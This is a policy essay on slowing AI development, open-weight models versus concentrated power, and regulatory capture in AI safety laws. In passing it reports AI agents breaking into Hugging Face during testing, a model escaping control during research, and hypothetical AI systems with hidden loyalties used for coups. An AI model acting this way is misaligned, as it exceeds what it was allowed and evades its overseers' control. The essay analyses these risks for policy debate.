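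Companies have used this argument to justify their own existence. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's reasoning that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused laboratories to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without leading. That makes the safety argument for being first weaker than the commercial one.

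Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. The company still delayed a model on its own that November. One company can evidently delay a model briefly, but it might act differently if a competitor were about to overtake it.

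### Would China take the lead?

Belrose feared that a pause in only some countries would move advanced research to places with weaker rules. For now, American developers seem to have some room to delay. Mowshowitz describes a very large gap between open and closed models in November, when no open model was yet in the class of Anthropic's Fable. Since China's leading models are mostly open, this is partly a gap between the two countries. He adds that Alibaba's new model, Qwen4 Max, was still behind another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. China may have stronger unreleased models, and Amodei's estimate sets only an upper limit on the American lead. But even a four-month lead would allow a delay of several weeks.

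America's lead also depends on what China can copy or buy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). These measures would give the US more time without requiring American companies to go faster. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown might slow them too.

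The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress on AI. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, and that China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. Within two weeks, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The channel helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit either country's training runs.

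Amodei wants to go further and put a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers it just about possible. The precedent is encouraging but slow, since Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963 and did not sign the first SALT agreement until 1972.

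Katja Grace, who later ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, questioned the idea of an AI race in "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022. She pointed out that people have held back many technologies that somebody wanted, including human cloning, and complained that people dismissed coordination on AI without trying it. Of her examples, only nuclear weapons offered as much money or military power as AI, and they spread despite strong efforts to stop them, though more slowly than people had feared.

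Grace's stronger point is that racing makes sense only if winning is worth the added danger. In an invented example, suppose a country values its own victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5, and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, the rival builds superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both race, the country wins half the time, so avoiding catastrophe is worth 0.75 on average. Racing is then better only if the risk of catastrophe is below 40%, because 0.6 × 0.75 is also 0.45. If the country values a rival's victory at 0.8, the limit falls to 20%.

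The answer changes if the rival is careless. If that rival would run a 40% risk even without a race, and its victory is again worth half as much as one's own, racing makes sense as long as the risk with a race stays below 60%. So the argument about careless developers can be sound, but it depends on an estimate of how much the race adds to the danger, which people who appeal to China usually leave out.

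Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei should separate the question of whether a pause is feasible from whether it is desirable. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If so, enforcement is the only obstacle, and if not, the risk of China building powerful AI first isn't Amodei's real reason for opposing a pause.

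### When does speed lower the total risk?

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell gave accelerationists their most careful argument in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024). They start with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year. Technology may raise that rate at first, but what matters for the long run is whether a catastrophe ever happens, which depends on the sum of the yearly hazards. If the hazard rate in year *t* is δ(*t*), the chance of surviving is

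exp(−∫δ(*t*) d*t*).

Some risks build up with time. While two countries have nuclear weapons aimed at each other, every year brings another chance of war, whether or not anyone invents anything. If better technology would eventually make the world safer, people should want to get through the dangerous stage quickly. Suppose the stage lasts 50 years with a hazard of 0.5% a year. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. At double speed the stage lasts 25 years, and the chance falls to about 12%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly hazard would continue indefinitely.

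Other risks come with each new technology, such as the first test of a new weapon or the first launch of a superintelligence. If people must make ten risky inventions, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18% no matter how quickly they make them, unless hurrying makes each invention riskier.

| | From passing time | From the ten inventions | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
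| Normal speed, 2% risk per invention | 22% | 18% | 36% |
| Double speed, 2% per invention | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| Double speed, 4% per invention | 12% | 34% | 41% |

In this example, doubling the speed lowers the total risk as long as hurrying doesn't raise the risk per invention above about 3.2%.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell add a second reason to expect growth to help. As in Charles Jones's model, people value their lives more relative to extra consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to spend more on safety. If governments respond well, the hazard rate rises and then falls as technology advances. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality follows such a path as countries develop. Faster growth then brings the safer period forward.

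They name two exceptions, bad policy and risks that acceleration itself adds, and both matter for AI. Misalignment is mainly a risk of the second kind, because the danger comes from building and running a particular system. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing models, and OpenAI's September escape happened during research. A company that does this work twice as fast has less time to find faults each time. Faster AI could still reduce risks that build up with time, for example by producing vaccines against engineered diseases, but that is a stronger reason to speed up vaccine research than to speed up frontier models.

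The model is also of little use for judging a delay of a few months. Its strongest conclusion is that stopping permanently in a dangerous world isn't safe, which most supporters of a temporary pause accept.

### Slowing AI that builds AI

Rushing becomes more dangerous if AI speeds up its own development. In September 2026, Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* described a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, suggested that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model takes half as long to arrive, safety researchers have half as long to study the current one, and they may learn less about it unless AI speeds up their work too.

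In July, about 1,300 employees of the main Western laboratories, including chief scientists and co-founders, had warned of this problem in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause. The letter is good evidence that people close to the work worry about its speed, though many of them continued that work.

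In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies first give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, and finally their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was immediately binding on Anthropic. Altman promised to match it, but Mowshowitz writes that by December neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators full employee access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

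The November essay sets out five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing in general. Freedom Bunker describes the self-improvement limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and says an agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work.

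A waiting period matters more as AI gets faster. If each model has to help build its successor, a waiting period limits how many generations a company can build in a year.

| Time needed to build the next model | No waiting period | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would barely slow a company down, but a 90-day wait would limit it to about four model generations a year, even if AI did the work almost instantly. Companies could keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress would be somewhat faster than in the table. They might also disagree with regulators about which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

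Many people doubt that AI companies should decide how fast AI advances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company, Anthropic, was winning it. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, since a legal waiting period would apply to Anthropic too.

Musk proposed a weaker measure. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he says that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. That would protect people from criminals with powerful models, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because the models that attacked Hugging Face hadn't been released.

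## Is concentrated control of AI more dangerous than misaligned AI?

Which danger is greater depends mostly on whether AI systems will obey their owners. If they do, the worst case is that a few owners use them to rule everyone else, but who owns them matters much less if they don't obey. Many accelerationists expect AI to obey, so they fear concentrated control more, and some conclude that developers should publish their best models for anyone to use. Their fear is reasonable, but publishing models would help less than they hope because it doesn't spread the computing power needed to run them.

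### The case for open models

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free machine learning course fast.ai, made the fullest case in July 2023. He was answering "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper by a group that included many people connected to OpenAI and Google. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences to build them. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued roughly as follows:

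1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can make one that works only for good purposes.
2. To rule out misuse, a government has to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. The company's own staff still have the whole model. They can retrain it, study it and use it to build a better one, so they pull further ahead.
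4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, such groups could become "more powerful than any state."

Anyone who wanted power would then try to get the full model too. Some would use bribery or theft, since a model is only a set of numbers and easy to copy. Others would train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, an amount any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The rich and the ruthless would end up with full access, leaving everyone else with the restricted service.

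Howard's argument requires leaks to be common enough to defeat the controls but rare enough to leave power concentrated. If stolen copies reached every large company, government and criminal gang, no small group would be far more powerful than the rest, though ordinary people would still be at a disadvantage.

Howard would prefer governments to regulate how people use AI. They could make people liable for the harm they cause, secure places such as chemical laboratories, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive equipment. He reasons that developing a model can't be harmful because it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was only testing them. Howard could answer that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside AI companies before release, which is close to the regulation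 of development he opposes.

Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks much too confident now that AI is speeding up its own development. Faster progress makes safety rules more urgent, but it also makes his worry about insiders more urgent.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said it would be a "catastrophe" if a small number of companies controlled AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). His concern covers knowledge and culture as well as force. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees* reports his warning that a few assistants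 controlling everyone's "digital diet" would be extremely dangerous for democracy. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, he repeated the point about companies in both the United States and China, according to the CFA Institute (2026).

LeCun can treat concentrated control as the greater danger because he thinks misalignment is a solvable engineering problem. In a post quoted by Futurism, he says intelligence has "nothing to do with a desire to dominate". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and to be as safe as careful engineering has made aeroplanes. But he also thinks those systems will need a different design from today's language models, so his confidence is about machines that nobody has built yet. The models that companies publish now are mostly language models.

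Mark Zuckerberg gave a third version in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He had commercial reasons, chiefly frustration with Apple's restrictions on Meta's apps, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI*. He also argued that open models are safer because outsiders can look for faults in them. If everyone has similar models, he argued, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running the models on far more computers.

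Howard wants openness to narrow the gap between the strong and the weak, while Zuckerberg relies on the gap in computing power to protect the public. If computing power is as unequal as Zuckerberg assumes, open models can't do much to protect the public when a government or a large company is the threat.

### What it takes to rank concentration first

Suppose the most powerful AI systems have a chance *q* of obeying their owners. Assume a 50% chance that they cause a permanent catastrophe if they don't obey, and a 10% chance that their owners use them to seize permanent power if they do. With these invented figures, whether misalignment or concentrated control is the greater danger depends on *q*.

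| Chance that AI obeys | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Risk of permanent rule by a few |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 83% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.9% |

Someone who is 99% sure that AI will obey should worry roughly twenty times as much about its owners as about the AI. The table also implies, uncomfortably for safety researchers, that better alignment makes an AI takeover much less likely but a human takeover slightly more likely, since a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably follows orders.

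The answer also depends on whether people could recover. Extinction is permanent, but dictatorships have ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or economies failed, and some AI-backed ones might end too. Buterin fears that AI-backed dictatorships would last, because a ruler with enough machines could watch everyone.

Howard adds that bad regulation may be impossible to undo. But a single model is much easier to release later than to take back. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November. Waiting keeps open the choice to release or withhold a model only while no developer has an overwhelming lead, because a developer that far ahead would have little reason to share.

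The ranking supports publishing open models only if doing so reduces the danger of concentration without adding as much danger elsewhere. Suppose someone thinks a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, and that half of the dictatorships that seemed permanent would fall fairly soon. Publishing would then have to lower the risk of dictatorship by about four percentage points for each point of extinction risk it adds. If a dictatorship would certainly last and be as bad as extinction, one point is enough. Advocates of open models rarely make this comparison, because most of them think publishing adds almost no extinction risk.

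### How the camps rank the two dangers

Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz was the most explicit of the market techno-optimists on this question. In a written statement to a Senate forum on AI, he called policies that let a few large corporations dictate the future of AI "among the most dangerous risks" for Americans. He also claimed, falsely, that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their answers. Researchers were still arguing in late 2026 about how much of a model they could interpret. The false claim matters to his ranking of the risks, because it is harder to dismiss the chance that a system will misbehave if you can't explain how it works.

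| Camp | Danger it puts first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of e/acc | Concentration | Verdon thinks a group with a large lead in AI could dominate the rest |
| Market techno-optimists | Concentration | They expect people to control AI, and fear rules that leave only a few companies |
| Advocates of open models | Concentration | Howard thinks secrecy gives insiders too much power, and LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe |
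| Defensive acceleration | Both | Buterin thinks a remedy for one can cause the other |
| Progress studies and abundance | Misuse, accidents and foreign theft | They expect testing and security to deal with most dangers |
| Successionists | Neither | They care more about what replaces people than about who is in charge |

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%. He also said that handing all AI to one powerful organisation could create a "Big Brother" that nobody could escape. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, ranked rogue AI as the greater danger, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. He suspected that trust in authority explains more of the disagreement than technical arguments do. He attributed his own trust to growing up in Australia, with decent schools and a fairly benign government, and Buterin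 replied that he comes from Russia.

Buterin also had a good reply to people who would accept a powerful AI authority as the lesser evil. They usually picture their own government running it. He asked them to imagine it run by a major government picked at random, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one.

In November 2023 Buterin ran online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or have AI delayed by ten years for everyone. On each of three platforms, he ran separate polls with a corporation, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. In all nine polls, most respondents chose delay, and in seven they did so by at least two to one. Jack Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal" in Import AI (2023).

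The polls gave strikingly consistent results, but each was small, and the respondents had chosen to follow Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, a system designed to work without a central authority. They were especially unlikely to vote for a monopoly. Buterin also gave them no option to develop AI quickly and publish it. The results therefore support a slowdown better than they support the open-source case for speed, and Buterin wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular if governments required developers to publish everything else.

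Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is one of the best-known scientists to fear losing control of AI. Yet in his statement to the Senate forum he named the concentration of power as the risk factor common to several dangers. An organisation could hold that power if it kept control of a very capable AI, and the AI could hold it if the organisation lost control. A misaligned superintelligence would be the most extreme concentration of power in history, so someone who fears concentration has a reason to fear misalignment too.

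### How a few people could seize power

The most careful argument for worrying about concentrated control comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, they ask how one person or a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and they identify three changes that would make a coup easier.

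The first, which Buterin also fears, is that AI replaces the soldiers and officials a coup now needs, who might refuse to cooperate or warn somebody.

The second is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might train military robots that passed every security test and later followed the company's orders instead of the army's. This would be hard to detect. OpenAI needed at least nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no one had helped those agents disobey, so a loyalty that a developer deliberately hid would presumably be harder to find.

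The third is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might be the only people with AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use this advantage to gain more power until a coup became possible.

All three depend on AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. The paper analyzes a threat and isn't evidence that anyone is planning a coup. But governments already use simpler AI in similar ways. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Russian police let protests go ahead, identify the participants with facial recognition cameras, and visit them at home days or months later. He believes Russian forces used the same method in occupied parts of Ukraine in 2022. The state still depends on officers to make the visits, but it needs far fewer of them to intimidate a city's residents.

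To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies had systems as good as the president's, for example, he would lose his advantage over them.

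Publishing a model's weights would also end exclusive access and let outsiders search the model for hidden loyalties. But it would give the model's abilities to everyone, including people who want to build weapons. It also wouldn't help with the first danger, because a general could command robots running an open model as easily as robots running a closed one. That danger calls for laws about who may command the robots, and for people inside the chain of command who can refuse.

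The two dangers also make each other worse. A coup plotter who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would remove the people best placed to notice if the AI began to pursue its own goals. So even people who fear only misaligned AI have good reason to prevent coups.

### What open weights leave unequal

Publishing a model gives everyone the same program, but those with more chips can run more copies of it. Suppose one copy needs eight advanced chips. A university laboratory with 80 chips could run ten copies, while a company with 100,000 chips could run 12,500. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the company has 1,250 times as many researchers.

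Howard hoped that volunteers could train large models together over the internet by pooling the graphics cards in their gaming computers. In 2023, those cards had more total capacity than the chips used for AI. Such efforts exist, but companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, where fast connections let chips work together much more efficiently than home computers can.

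In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin gave a narrower defence. A person who runs a model at home can keep private data private and adapt the model to unusual tasks, and no company can withdraw it. He pointed out that these advantages apply only to models small enough for home computers, and suggested that regulators exempt those and concentrate on larger ones. The distinction is sensible, and he said some British officials liked it. But home computers improve, so an exemption that depends on hardware would extend to more dangerous models every few years.

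Buterin also doubts that competition among developers would spread power if computing remained unequal, because a lead can widen when growth speeds up. If two systems with abilities of 1 and 1.2 both double every year, the leader stays 20% ahead. The lead widens if AI improves itself, so that each system's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability. If ability *x* grows at the rate *x*² a year, the lead develops as follows.

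| Months | Weaker system | Stronger system | Stronger divided by weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 9.6 | 5 | 30 | 6 |

Growth like this can't continue for long, because chips and electricity run out. But it shows how a group of evenly matched developers could quickly become one leader and several stragglers. Publishing the leader's weights would help the stragglers catch up, which may be the best argument for openness in a world of self-improving AI. But the leader would be least willing to publish once it had pulled ahead, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

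### Open models can go wrong too

Howard compares open models to open-source software such as Linux, which is fairly secure partly because many people look for its flaws. When someone finds one, developers repair it, and careful users install the repair. If someone discovers that a published model will help design a virus, its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the virus will keep the old one. Howard accepts that an open model can never come with the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because people can retrain it for any purpose.

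Misalignment is also harder to correct once a model has been published. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July and pause its training in September because the models ran on its own computers. If a published model turned out to have the same fault, thousands of strangers might be running copies that the developer could not switch off. The copies could also fail together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

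Openness does help people understand such faults, because outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, while a company may refuse them access to a closed one. But researchers can learn a great deal from a year-old model instead of the newest one, and by then people have had a chance to see how criminals use similar systems.

### Where open models stood in 2026

By mid-2024, Meta's open Llama models had mostly caught up with closed competitors in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024). But Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

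The gap looked larger in late 2026. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 58. SiliconANGLE (September 2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 (45) and Kimi K3 (44). Index points don't convert neatly into months, but these scores fit the large gap Mowshowitz described in November.

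If open models are only three months behind the newest systems, they can prevent a company or government from getting too far ahead, but defenders have just three months to prepare for criminal misuse. An 18-month gap gives defenders more time, but the open models then offer little protection against a powerful group with the newest system. No gap satisfies both Howard and people who fear misuse.

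Open models also depend on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing them. In July 2025, a year after his essay praising openness, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, August 2026, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). He may have changed his mind about safety or about what made commercial sense, and outsiders can't tell which. People who relied on Meta for open models had no say in the decision.

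The Chinese companies that now lead in open models could also stop publishing them, whether for profit or because their government told them to. For now, their models are some protection against an American monopoly. Anyone can run them without sending data to China, but their developers chose what to train them on, so LeCun's worry about who shapes people's information applies here too.

On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for open models, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, September 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the promise, since people who download models need chips to run them. But the purchase gives the largest seller of AI chips control of the site, and anyone who supports open models because they distrust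 powerful companies now has to trust Nvidia to keep it open.

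## Are AI safety rules a form of regulatory capture?

The AI safety laws that American states have passed mostly don't fit the accelerationists' account of regulatory capture, because they exempt the small companies that accelerationists say they crush. But AI companies have persuaded legislators to weaken rules, and some have paid to prevent new ones, which can also be capture.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

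Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), where he argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it run in their favour. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to ten companies, each customer loses $1 and has little reason to object, while each company gains $10 million and can easily afford a lobbyist. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where railways had more to lose from trucks, and higher where farmers relied on them.

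In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, used the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays to explain how such rules win public support. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who never had to meet with the Baptists, profited from a day without legal competition.

Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers for his June 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and kept everyone else out. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). Fortune reports that he later expanded on the comparison in a podcast, using Prohibition as the example and organised crime as the bootleggers. Yandle's Sunday laws and Prohibition are better examples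 of bootleggers profiting from a rule than of bootleggers helping to bring it about. There is little evidence that gangsters campaigned for Prohibition.

Andreessen's accusation of regulatory capture had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, although he added that the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies. Licensing is a common way to keep competitors out, and OpenAI would almost certainly have got a licence.

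Regulatory capture is also likely in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than the officials who would regulate them. Officials who recognise how little they know then ask the companies for advice.

### Four tests

Andreessen's charge is hard to judge as a claim about motives, but four questions make it easier to check.

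1. Who drafted the rule?
2. Does it cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones?
3. Does the industry support it?
4. Is it weaker than the public case for it requires?

The second question matters most for Andreessen's version. Suppose a rule costs every company $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with $10 million in revenue, 0.4% for a company with $500 million and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. The largest company would gain an advantage even if it opposed the rule. If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and most of the advantage disappears.

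Industry support for an AI safety rule does not by itself prove regulatory capture. Companies may support a rule because it hurts their competitors, because it requires nothing they don't already do, or because they think it is right.

### The state laws

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 with help from campaign groups that included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked for several of those amendments, which dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

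Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's worry. The better capture argument against the bill was that start-ups building on Meta's published models might have suffered if fear of lawsuits had made Meta stop publishing them. But Meta opposed the bill, so it would be odd to call that Meta's capture strategy.

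Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on a report by academics and other experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. It became law in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties.

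New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, started out tougher. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53 and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result.

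| Rule | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in the House of Representatives) | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
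| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |

The revenue limit protects small companies. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $34 million in three years, so a limit based only on computing operations would gradually reach smaller developers. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue could build a dangerous model and escape SB 53's main duties. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover such a laboratory.

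CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. One would expect this if companies had captured the process to weaken the laws, but also if cautious legislators were passing the first laws on a new subject, so the pattern alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

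In 2026, legislators in California and Illinois (SB 315) took up rules on outside auditors for AI companies. Companies could capture such rules by influencing the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top marks to mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. An AI company that can choose and pay its auditor can likewise look for a lenient one. Whether such a rule protects the public therefore depends largely on who licenses the auditors, who assigns them, and whether the state can dismiss one that misses an obvious fault.

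### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about why people should be afraid of AI. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

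Dario Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies earning less than $500 million a year. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Amodei is more convincing about SB 53, which fails the second test for capture. Sacks's other charge attributes too much to one company. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of the bills concerned subjects such as deepfakes, which Anthropic had little reason to care about.

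Sacks was right that Anthropic lobbied hard on AI regulation. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had urged members of Congress to vote against a ban on state AI regulation, which annoyed White House staff. A reputation for safety probably also helps Anthropic sell to cautious businesses, and an exemption for small companies doesn't remove that benefit. But this is an ordinary commercial advantage that any competitor can earn by being careful.

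### Anthropic writes its own bill

A year later, Anthropic gave its critics a better case. On 16 October 2026 Politico revealed that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

1. Developers test their most capable models and publish the findings.
2. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, review each company and its models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
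3. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists must tell the department within 72 hours.
4. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

The judge could act only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws, including California's.

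Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from supporters of AI regulation, several of whom were furious. Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law, partly because it seemed to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He also noted that nobody would license the evaluators, so they could compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least troublesome review.

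The most damaging criticism drew on a framework Anthropic had published in June, in which the company supported letting Congress override state laws only in return for a strong federal one. Even then, Anthropic (2026) wanted the override to cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't have overridden any of them.

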